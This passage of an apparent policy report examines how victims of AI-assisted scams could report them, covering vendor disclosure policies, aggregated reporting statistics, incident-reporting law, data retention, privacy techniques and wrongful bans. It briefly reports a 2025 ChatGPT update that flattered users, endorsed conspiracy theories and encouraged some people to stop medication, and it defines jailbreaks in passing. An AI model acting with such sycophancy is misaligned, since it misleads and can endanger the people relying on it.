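| Steps to reproduce | Can list the prompts | Never saw the prompts |
| Harm | Often hypothetical | Real, with dates and amounts |
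| Evidence | The model's answers | The scammer's messages and payment details |

A developer would need the man's messages to search its stored outputs. He can upload them as evidence, but the fields that Longpre and colleagues list don't include one for the exact wording of a message, the sender's number or a wallet address. A report recipient's software would have to extract these from a screenshot or a free-text description.

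A fairly easy fix would be for the form to ask at the start whether the reporter used the AI system or someone else may have used it against them. Possible victims would skip the questions about versions and prompts and paste in the messages they received. The site could send their reports to every developer that had agreed to search for such text, rather than relying on a model's name. Because the code is open source, a fraud hotline could build this version itself.

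The omission probably reflects who took part in the design. The 32 organisations included AI developers, universities, security bodies and Thorn, a child safety group, but no bank, police force or organisation for fraud victims. Some of the academics asked whether the form was for ordinary users or experts, and the designers decided to serve both, though a scam victim is often neither a user of the model nor an expert.

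### What AI companies accept in their own programmes

A company's rules can exclude a report even when it is sent to the right place. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security flaws in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took the companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products, then searched company websites and the main platforms that run programmes for reporting such flaws.

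About 40% of the vendors offered rewards for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. The remaining 36% had no public channel for security reports. Only 8% of companies that provide AI models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data science and machine learning platforms.

Vendors with a reporting channel didn't always accept reports of abuse. Only 48 of the 264 vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Harmful or insecure output was in scope in ten cases and out of scope in 12, so at most ten vendors, or under 4%, explicitly accepted reports of it. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and three put them in scope. By contrast, unauthorised access to data was in scope in every policy that mentioned it.

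Google explained that it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and Meta excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Google's reason makes sense when a curious user gets a chatbot to swear, but not for fraud, where the user is content with the answer and someone else is harmed. Even so, a reward programme is poorly suited to most scam reports. When a model translates a friendly message for a scammer, engineers may find nothing to fix, and the useful response is to investigate the account.

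The low figure therefore doesn't show that 96% of vendors ignore abuse, because some direct such reports to other channels. Google has a separate programme for abuse risks, and OpenAI has a form for reporting content that breaks its rules, which Longpre and colleagues included in their comparison. Piao and colleagues examined security policies and didn't count every abuse form. Their data also end in August 2025, and many companies had revised their rules in the two years before that. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of how developers treat reports from victims.

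### When many weak reports add up

A report that is too vague to investigate may still matter if hundreds of others resemble it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system built on this idea. People affected by a particular AI product would report bad experiences, an organisation would analyse the reports together as they arrived, and certain patterns would trigger action. The organisation could be the developer, a business customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

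Developers have occasionally learned of harms by accident, through social media. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, agree with conspiracy theories and encourage some people to stop taking their medication. So many users complained online about the same behaviour that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. This worked because the problem was widespread and easy to show in a funny screenshot, neither of which is true of a romance scam.

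The proposal borrows from VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. A single report proves little, since people fall ill for many reasons, so analysts look for problems that appear more often than expected after a particular vaccine. Dai and colleagues contrast this with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned. The bank must respond, but the authors know of no enforcement or new law that came from patterns in the complaints.

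It is hard to decide when the number of reports is higher than expected. Suppose a fraud hotline normally gets 20 reports a week about one type of scam text, and this week it gets 40. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, chance alone would produce 40 or more in about one week in 19,000. But a hotline that tracked 1,000 equally common scams would make 52,000 such checks a year and could expect nearly three false alarms. A television programme about the scam could also double the reports without any change in the scam.

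Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test that deals with the problem of repeated checks. It looks for groups that suffer more harm than others, and flags a group if

its share of the reports > β × its share of the population,

where β is a threshold chosen in advance. The test limits the total risk of a false alarm however long the monitoring lasts, and applies a stricter standard when it watches many groups. Suppose Spanish speakers make up 10% of a chatbot's users and β is 1.75. The test would look for strong evidence that they account for more than 17.5% of reports.

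The group might just be more willing to complain, so the organisation has to assume a limit on how many more reports it files per harmful event. If Spanish speakers file at most 1.25 times as many as the average user, their true risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. On vaccine and mortgage data, the method found groups that researchers already knew were at higher risk, using only a fraction of the original data.

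After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, but only later analysis showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that comparing VAERS reports by demographic group from the start could have revealed this sooner. Similarly, an AI scam that targets one language community might look minor in the national total.

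### When nobody knows how many people were exposed

All of this depends on knowing how many people use the system. Suppose complaints about a chatbot rise from 100 in March to 200 in June. If the chatbot had one million users throughout, the complaint rate doubled, from 1 to 2 per 10,000 users. If it grew from one million users to four million, the rate fell by half, to 0.5 per 10,000. The developer can tell which of these happened, but an outside organisation may not have the user numbers to do so.

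The group test needs only each group's share of the population, not the total size, but shares can be just as hard to find. If an outsider doesn't know whether Spanish speakers are 10% or 20% of users, they can't tell whether a 20% share of the reports is normal or twice what it should be.

The number of users also doesn't measure how many people are at risk from scams. The people at risk are those who receive the messages, and one ChatGPT account can write to thousands of them. Dai, Raji and colleagues allow for reports from people who never used the product, such as the patients of a doctor who takes notes with AI. But their method requires every report to concern a particular system, which those patients can identify by finding out what the doctor uses. Scam targets usually can't find out which system the scammer used.

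Aggregating reports could still help after a developer has traced some of them to its own model. The developer knows how many conversations it has in each language, so it can compare rates across languages. Suppose it finds six confirmed scam messages per million conversations in Swahili and two per million in English. Its safeguards might work less well in Swahili, or Swahili speakers might report more scams, but either way the developer would know to investigate its Swahili conversations. The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI can't support such a comparison because it isn't tied to any product.

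### What the law already requires

Two prominent laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. California's SB 53 covers frontier developers, which train the models that need the most computing power. Two law firms, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and McGuireWoods (2025), summarize California's definitions and deadlines.

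| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers |
| What counts | Events such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Events such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or death or injury after the theft of a model or loss of control over it |
| Deadline | Usually 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive events | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
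| Can a victim file? | Not under Article 73, though anyone can complain that a company has broken the Act | Yes, but only about an event that meets the definition |

An ordinary scam falls outside both the EU Act and SB 53. A general chatbot used to translate messages isn't normally a high-risk system under the EU Act. SB 53 applies the term "catastrophic" only to risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All the AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled $893 million, which is below the financial threshold for a single incident.

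Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from California's emergency services office, links to a portal where both developers and members of the public can already file confidential reports. According to the law's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the form must collect the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A scam victim could describe the event but would struggle to explain why it qualifies. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries, which should show whether the public uses the portal.

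The European timetable is less certain. The incident reporting rules in Article 73 of the EU AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes them as an early warning system that also holds providers accountable. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a later regulation postponed the main duties for a large group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but it isn't clear whether this also delays incident reporting.

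Article 55 of the Act is more relevant to AI fraud. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A very large fraud might count as serious harm to property, but the developer could report it only after learning that it had happened and that its model had played a part.

### One entry point or several

A single public website for AI harms would be easy to advertise, and victims wouldn't have to work out whom to tell. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries and found a working example. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then sends each one to the right agency. The aviation regulator instead runs at least eight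 voluntary programmes for pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and other groups, so it can tailor the questions to each group.

Consumers tend to complain to whoever is closest. In a European Commission survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of people with a product problem had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a public authority. For a scam victim, the closest organizations are the bank and the messaging app, not an AI company. Most victims would probably never visit a new website for AI harms, because they may not know that AI was involved.

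Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, favour extending existing systems where possible. They would send a report about AI in a medical device through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) existing channels, with a way to alert other agencies. The same approach would suit fraud. Victims could keep reporting to their bank, the FBI or Britain's 7726 service, and these would pass suitable messages to developers in a common format like FLARE-AI's. Researchers who find a jailbreak would still use a specialised form, because they can answer its technical questions.

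Either arrangement would need a way to choose which reports to read first. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a supervisor with more reports than it could handle. Prioritizing the reports that looked most dangerous dealt better with severe risks, but it could neglect problems raised by the public, who might then report less. This result is partly built into the simulation, which assigns much higher typical damage to experts' reports than to ordinary users' reports. Neglect is still a real risk for scams, where each loss looks small compared with a stolen model but the total may be enormous. A supervisor could reserve some of its time for a random sample of public reports.

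### Who should have to report

Voluntary reporting can work well when people trust it. Wei and Heim describe the American aviation reporting system, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to confess mistakes to the agency that regulates them, and which has received over two million reports since 1975. A similar scheme for railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI companies compete fiercely and guard their technical details, so they could easily behave more like the railways.

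Companies report more when the law requires it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, who have to report, supply 90% of the reports in an FDA safety database. But vague duties are easier to evade, and very broad ones can overwhelm a regulator with trivial reports. Gailmard and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators start by requiring AI developers to report only the most severe events, while letting anyone else report lesser harm voluntarily.

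This division suits accidents better than fraud. A device manufacturer usually learns from hospitals or patients that its device has failed, but an AI developer may never hear about a scam, so requiring it to report what it knows would produce few cases. Most scam texts also cause no loss, so they wouldn't meet a threshold based on harm. Yet a text that somebody recognised and ignored can lead to the same account as one that cost a victim £2,000. Safety researchers call such events near misses, and by one estimate in Wei and Heim they can be up to 300 times as common as harmful ones.

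A duty to respond to reports would help fraud victims more than a duty to file them. Since 2023, China has required generative AI providers to give users a way to report problems. American banks have to answer complaints forwarded by the consumer bureau. A law could combine the two by requiring large AI developers to accept scam messages from recognised reporting bodies, search for them within a fixed time and say whether they found a match. Victims could still report voluntarily to organisations they already know. To keep the workload manageable, the law could start with a few thousand messages a month, chosen partly at random.

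## Privacy and wrongful accusation when reports are shared and records searched

To find the account behind a scam, an AI developer needs private information about many people who have done nothing wrong. Some of it is in the victim's report, and the rest is in the developer's own records.

### Whose information is in one reported chat

In February 2026 OpenAI described a network of scammers from Cambodia who posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia, partly with an automated chatbot. Suppose one of those men, a student in Surabaya, gives his bank the whole chat and the bank wants to pass it to OpenAI. The chat could hold information about five people:

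- The student. Besides his name and payments, it has what he told somebody he hoped to date, perhaps about his health, religion or sexual history.
- His mother. He may have explained that he couldn't send more money because she needed surgery.
- The woman in the photos. If the scammers copied her pictures from social media, anyone who searches for them may find her.
- The owner of the bank account that received the money, who may have lent it to someone without knowing why.
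- The person typing, who may be working under threat, like the man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar.

Only the student chose to report anything, and he can't consent for the others. The sender may also be a victim, and an investigator who treats the sender only as a suspect could cause further harm.

Reporting channels collect very different amounts of a chat. WhatsApp receives the last five messages. According to *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I’ve Sent?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), Facebook Messenger receives 30, while moderators at Signal and Matrix don't see the reported message. A bank or police force may accept months of conversation.

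### What people expect when they report

Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 users of encrypted messaging apps for an average of 68 minutes each. Participants arranged cards on a digital board to show who they thought would receive a report and what it would contain. They then decided what they would report in invented harassment cases where the abuse followed a message that revealed something personal.

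Most participants expected the company to see the reported message and some of the messages around it, and to store reports for some time. Almost none minded sharing account and device details, which they assumed the company already had, but they were much more careful about sharing what they had written.

Participants generally wanted to share just enough for a moderator to decide. One woman would have reported two abusive messages and left out a third that contained her photo. She would have shared the entire chat if the moderators couldn't see her email address, phone number or linked accounts. Nearly all participants wanted more control over what went into a report.

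The participants named four ways a company might use old reports: building better tools against harassment, planning its products, helping the police and targeting advertisements. They had few objections to the first two, but some strongly disliked the use for advertising. They didn't mention sending reports to an AI developer, so a reporting form should ask about that separately.

These findings can't show how common such views are. The researchers recruited partly through online forums about privacy, and most participants had received spam, not harassment. People who have just lost their savings may care more about stopping the scammer than about privacy, or may be even more embarrassed by what they wrote.

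### Whose records a search examines

When a developer searches for a reported message, its software compares the message with every user's stored conversations from the period. People see only the matches. But if only 29% of matches are correct, as in the earlier example, about 100 of the 140 matched accounts have nothing to do with the scam.

Those accounts could belong to a translation agency, a shop with a pushy advertisement or a journalist writing about scams. One could also belong to the student from Surabaya, if he had asked ChatGPT whether the dating agency was genuine. To rule out each account, an investigator has to read the text surrounding the match, and may learn about the user's illness or divorce.

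A developer can limit this by first showing investigators only the matching passage, without the user's name. Investigators would open the rest of the account only if the passage looked like part of a scam. The student's passage would probably begin with "Is this a scam?", and the investigator could stop there.

### How long developers keep conversations

A search can find only what the developer still has. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it and then removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day limit for deleted chats on Claude's consumer plans. Google (2026) deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, or after 72 hours if the user has turned off saved activity.

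Different data retention rules apply to businesses that build a model into their own software. OpenAI normally keeps their prompts and the model's responses in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets the period at 55 days for the Gemini service for software developers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires data from the company's strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, to be kept for at least 30 days. The data is then deleted automatically unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep it.

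The New Jersey scooter complaint shows how much these differences matter. The victim paid between 5 May and 22 July and complained on 14 August. If a developer had received the complaint that day under today's rules, it could have searched this far back:

| Where the scammers wrote their messages | Earliest messages a search could find |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Claude consumer account, chats not deleted | 5 May or earlier |
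| Gemini app, default setting | 5 May or earlier |
| Gemini app, saved activity off | 11 August |
| Gemini service for software developers | 20 June |
| OpenAI's business service, default setting | 15 July |
| Claude Fable 5.2, business account | About 15 July |
| Business account with no content kept | None |

A careful scammer could shorten the first two periods by deleting chats every evening. Anthropic can keep a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the rules, but they may never flag a harmless-looking translation. Anthropic can keep the safety scores from flagged chats for up to seven years. A score can show that an account has been flagged before, but it contains no text to match against a victim's report.

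Google keeps chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them, but separates them from the user's account. A match between a reported message and one of these chats could show that Gemini wrote the message without identifying the user who requested it.

For most models, Google's cloud service stores a business customer's prompts only if its classifiers find something suspicious, and then for up to 90 days. Customers with a master agreement are exempt from this storage by default. Even a stored prompt may not match the victim's report. If a scammer asks for a translation from Chinese into English, the log of prompts contains the Chinese original, but the victim can report only the English.

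OpenAI's rules for businesses allow it to keep data longer when this is reasonably necessary to protect "any third party from harm". A victim report could justify this. OpenAI could save the matching conversation and let the rest expire on schedule, which would intrude much less than keeping everyone's conversations for a year.

### When the business customer keeps the records

Some business customers have zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't keep their content, so an output search can't find it. A business that uses OpenAI's option to store its data in Canada or Japan must accept either this arrangement or a similar one that keeps its content out of the abuse logs.

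Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches to the problem in 2026. Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its strongest models, which it expected to be unpopular with customers. The rule also covers businesses that use Claude through a cloud provider. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires customers to turn on data sharing with Anthropic before they can use Claude Fable 5.

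OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across a customer's conversations while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The main exception is a suspected child abuse image, which OpenAI keeps for review and reporting.

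Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep the records in the customer's own cloud account and send alerts to the customer's staff. Meanwhile, some eligible customers may temporarily use the newer models for internal work with no retention.

Neither company describes a way to search these customer-held records for a scam message that a victim has reported. It seems technically possible for the developer to send the message to the automated system, which would search the records and return only "match" or "no match". Alerting the customer to a match would help an honest bank discover that criminals had stolen its login details, a problem Anthropic mentions. But if the customer sold software to scammers, the alert would be useless or worse, because it would warn the seller. Developers should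 therefore offer these arrangements only to customers whose identity and business they have checked.

### What data-protection law asks

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Consent is a poor basis for searching users' records, because a scammer would refuse it. For Gemini users in the EU and UK, Google relies on "legitimate interests". Its list of these interests includes responding to fraud that could affect Google, its users or the public, which covers fraud against people who have never used Gemini.

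A legitimate interest justifies a search only if the search is necessary for that interest and the interest outweighs the effect on the people whose data the developer examines. A developer could more easily justify searching last month's records for one reported message than searching continuously for anything that looks like romance. The developer must also tell users in general terms that it runs such searches.

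Sharing some parts of the student's chat needs stronger justification. The GDPR allows the use of information about health, religion and sex life only under a short list of exceptions, which doesn't include legitimate interests. The student could give explicit consent for his own information but not for his mother's. Removing the sensitive passages before sharing the chat would avoid most of the problem. The GDPR also restricts the use of data about criminal offences, which could affect a shared list of people companies have labelled as scammers.

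The bank also has to consider purpose. The student contacted it to recover his money, and sending his chat to an AI company is a different use. European law allows a new use if it is compatible with the original purpose, which depends partly on what the person would expect and how the new use could affect them. Finding the same scammer is fairly close to the original purpose, but training a chatbot on the student's messages is not. The bank's contract with the developer should forbid such training and set a date for deleting the report.

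Minimisation means using no more data than the purpose requires. For an output search, the developer usually needs the scammer's messages and their dates, but not the student's answers. A few answers can matter, though, if they show that a friendly-looking message was part of a fraud. The bank could send only the scammer's messages at first, and more of the conversation if an investigator asks.

If a European bank sends the report to a developer in the United States, it also needs a lawful way to transfer the data. Common options are the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, for companies that have joined it, and standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier transatlantic arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, so a reporting system should not depend on a single agreement. The developer could also run the search in Europe and send only the matches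 to its American investigators, which would reduce transfers but not always eliminate them.

American rules depend more on who holds the information. The Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act, which protects bank customers' financial information, has an exception for preventing fraud. The Stored Communications Act generally bars communications companies from voluntarily disclosing the content of messages, but allows it if either the sender or the recipient consents. A victim can therefore consent to the disclosure of both sides of a chat without the scammer's agreement. An extra question on a reporting form could obtain the victim's consent.

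The Stored Communications Act generally lets a provider examine messages on its own service, so the harder question for an AI developer is what it may then disclose. Courts haven't fully settled how this 1986 law applies to chatbot conversations. State privacy laws add duties, and the FTC can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises.

### Comparing lists without showing them

A bank could keep the student's chat and send the developer only the indicators, such as the scammers' phone number and wallet address. The developer would then not learn about the illness of the student's mother, but it also could not search for the scammers' wording. It would still receive personal data, because a phone number usually belongs to a person.

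The bank might try to send only a hash of the phone number, as NCMEC does with images. A hash is a code that nobody can turn back into the number, but the developer can hash the phone numbers in its own records and look for a match.

The weakness is that phone numbers are easy to guess. A ten-digit number has only ten billion possible values, and a computer that tries a billion a second would finish in

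10,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 10 seconds.

Anyone who obtained the bank's list of codes could recover every phone number on it. A deliberately slow hash function helps only a little. If each guess took a tenth of a second, 1,000 processors could still try every possible number in under 12 days. Long messages are much harder to guess, but comparing their hashes finds only exact copies.

A keyed hash combines the phone number with a secret key before calculating the code. Somebody who steals the codes but not the key can't test guesses. But the bank and the developer both need the key, and either could run the ten-second attack. In an exchange with over 100 member organisations, a single careless or dishonest member could expose the phone numbers.

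A separate organisation could keep the key and calculate codes for the members. If it limited each member to 10,000 phone numbers a day, a member would need about 2,700 years to try all ten billion. In the simplest version, however, the organisation would see every number members submitted.

Private set intersection avoids this. It lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. One common method works like a box with two locks that can go on in either order. The bank and the developer each choose a secret power and keep only the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number. Here the prime is 23, the bank's secret power is 3 and the developer's is 7:

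1. Both sides turn each phone number into a starting value with the same public function. Suppose the scammers' number becomes 5.
2. The bank calculates 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23, and sends 10 to the developer.
3. The developer raises 10 to the power of 7 and gets a remainder of 14.
4. The developer also has the scammers' number in its records. It raises 5 to the power of 7, gets a remainder of 17 and sends that to the bank.
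5. The bank raises 17 to the power of 3, gets a remainder of 14 and returns it.
6. The developer now has 14 from both lists, so it knows that this number is on both.

A number on only one list produces a value that matches none from the other list. Real systems use far larger numbers or a related kind of mathematics, so that neither side can work out the other's secret power. In this version, the developer learns which numbers match, and the bank learns only how many entries the developer sent.

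The two sides should agree to limit how many phone numbers the developer can enter, because a developer that entered all ten billion possible numbers would learn the bank's entire list. The developer's software still has to read all of its users' conversations to extract the phone numbers.

### Proving that a reported message is real

A dishonest person could invent a message and report somebody else for sending it. In an encrypted app, the company can't check its own copy because it can't read the chat. Wang and colleagues mention message franking, a technique that lets moderators verify who sent a reported message. Facebook developed a version for Messenger. In outline, it works as follows:

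1. The sender's app calculates a code from the message and a random key. It puts the message and key inside the encryption and leaves the code outside.
2. The messaging company adds a stamp to the code, made with its own secret key, that records the sender, recipient and time.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message, checks it against the code and saves the stamp.
4. If the recipient reports the message, the app sends the company the message, random key, code and stamp. The company recalculates the code and checks its stamp.

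Message franking lets a messaging company check that a reported message matches what the sender wrote. If the person reporting has altered a word, the check fails. Only the company is meant to be able to verify the proof, so that other people can't use it to expose what someone wrote in private. An AI developer would therefore have to trust the company's result. Franking also can't show that the sender meant the message seriously. Someone could report an authentic message that was a joke and omit the messages that made this obvious.

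To measure a trend, a messaging service could give the developer 10,000 reported messages and receive only the number that matched. Even a total can reveal something about one person. If a second search includes one more report and the total rises from 140 to 141, that report must have matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a small random number to each total and withholding very small totals. But a total doesn't identify which account to ban, so aggregate analysis can't replace the other methods when the aim is to stop a particular scammer.

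### False reports and wrongful bans

Most wrong reports are probably honest mistakes, but people also use reporting systems to attack others. Groups sometimes mass-report content they dislike to get it removed. AI attribution would give them a new way to attack people. For example, a shop's competitor could falsely report an advertisement that the shop had written with ChatGPT, and OpenAI would correctly trace it to an honest business.

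Developers should therefore treat a match as evidence of who generated the text, and look for separate evidence of fraud. They could check whether unrelated people had reported the same sender, whether the account had written as several invented people, or whether it had asked for money under a false name. Requiring several reports before acting would keep developers from acting on some malicious reports, but it would also protect a romance scammer with only a few victims.

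Another approach is to punish malicious reporting. In *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms*, Hakami, Shafin and colleagues surveyed 230 students at an American university about online abuse and interviewed 15 of them. They propose a system in which qualified users verify reports, victims receive certificates of abuse, and both confirmed abusers and abusive reporters pay for the process. Charging for malicious reports might discourage them, but fraud victims who already fear looking foolish may also fear having to pay for a mistake. A reporting channel could instead give less weight to reports from people whose past reports were false.

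A wrongly banned user can lose far more than access to a chatbot. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a software developer lost his Google account in November 2026 while trying to use Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Google blamed an error in its systems for detecting hijacked accounts and said the ban was unrelated to AI use. The case still worried other developers, because people can also use a Google account to store email, photos and files and to sign in to other websites. Google said that people who misuse Gemini lose access only to that service, after a warning. But in February, its policy for software developers allowed it to cut off access to other Google services for serious violations.

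A fault at OpenAI on 5 June also led to incorrect suspensions and affected some subscriptions and credits, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status notices. A person suspended by mistake could lose years of saved work, and a small company could lose the service its customers depend on, while a professional scammer may lose much less, especially one with spare accounts.

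This difference is a good reason to act in stages. Google's policy for software developers starts with an email to the customer, followed by usage limits, a temporary suspension and, as a last resort, closure. The email would warn a real scammer, so a developer with strong evidence of an active fraud should suspend the account before contacting the customer. With only one uncertain match, the developer should neither suspend the account nor contact the customer until a person has examined the account.

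### What appeals can correct

Anthropic publishes some of the best available figures on appeals. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). About 11% of appeals succeeded, up from 3% in the previous six months, when it overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase.

The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans, but the share of mistaken bans is probably higher. Appeals amounted to 3.5% of bans, and some innocent users may have given up or opened another account instead. If 1% of the bans that nobody appealed were wrong, that would add 110,000 mistakes. The figures cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from an unsupported country, so they don't measure how reliable the bans for fraud were.

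An appeal needs a reviewer who can recognise a mistake. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Facebook and Instagram users who lost their accounts to automated moderation and often had their appeals handled by AI too. When someone appeals a ban that began with a victim report, a person who wasn't involved in the original decision should review it.

An accused user also needs enough detail to respond. An honest shop can't correct a mistake if it is told only "You violated our fraud policy," but a copy of the report could reveal the complainant to a scammer. The developer could give the date and type of activity and quote the user's own text, as long as this doesn't identify the victim. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, it is the customer who has the conversation and can choose to show it to OpenAI to contest a decision.

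When an appeal succeeds, every company that received the accusation should also be told. If a developer has shared an innocent shop's phone number through an exchange, restoring the shop's ChatGPT account won't unblock its calls or payments. The exchange would need to send a correction to every member that downloaded the number, and those members would need to confirm they had removed it.

### Should developers search more widely?

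Anthropic argues that sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts, so a developer has to keep data long enough to connect them. The same applies to many scams, because a single translated message looks innocent. Supporters of wider searching could add that developers' classifiers already examine conversations that no one has complained about, and that a victim's report is a much better reason to look.

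OpenAI says automated systems can find such patterns while the customer keeps control of the data. That may work for large businesses, but Private Safety Processing doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI already stores most chats from those accounts until the user deletes them, so it could search them for reported scams without keeping anything longer.

One objection to wider searching is that people tell chatbots private things. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) compares these conversations with talking to a doctor or lawyer and says they could be "one of the most personally sensitive accounts you'll ever have". Users who expect staff to read their chats may stop asking for help, including help with scams. Software that finds who generated a scam message could also find who generated a protest leaflet, if a government reported the leaflet as dangerous.

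Developers can reduce that risk by accepting only reports of defined crimes from recognised organisations, recording every search and letting outside auditors examine the records. These rules would restrain the developer's own staff more effectively than a court. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats and business customers' content that it would normally have deleted, a requirement that lasted until September 2025. Police can also obtain prompts and responses with a search warrant, though Anthropic received only two government requests for content in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts.

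The objection is therefore much stronger against longer retention than against searching records that a developer already has. Developers should search those first, save the few conversations that match, and delete the rest on schedule. Faster reporting would then remove much of the need for longer retention. If the New Jersey victim had complained a week after the first payment, even a 30-day log would have covered the weeks before it.
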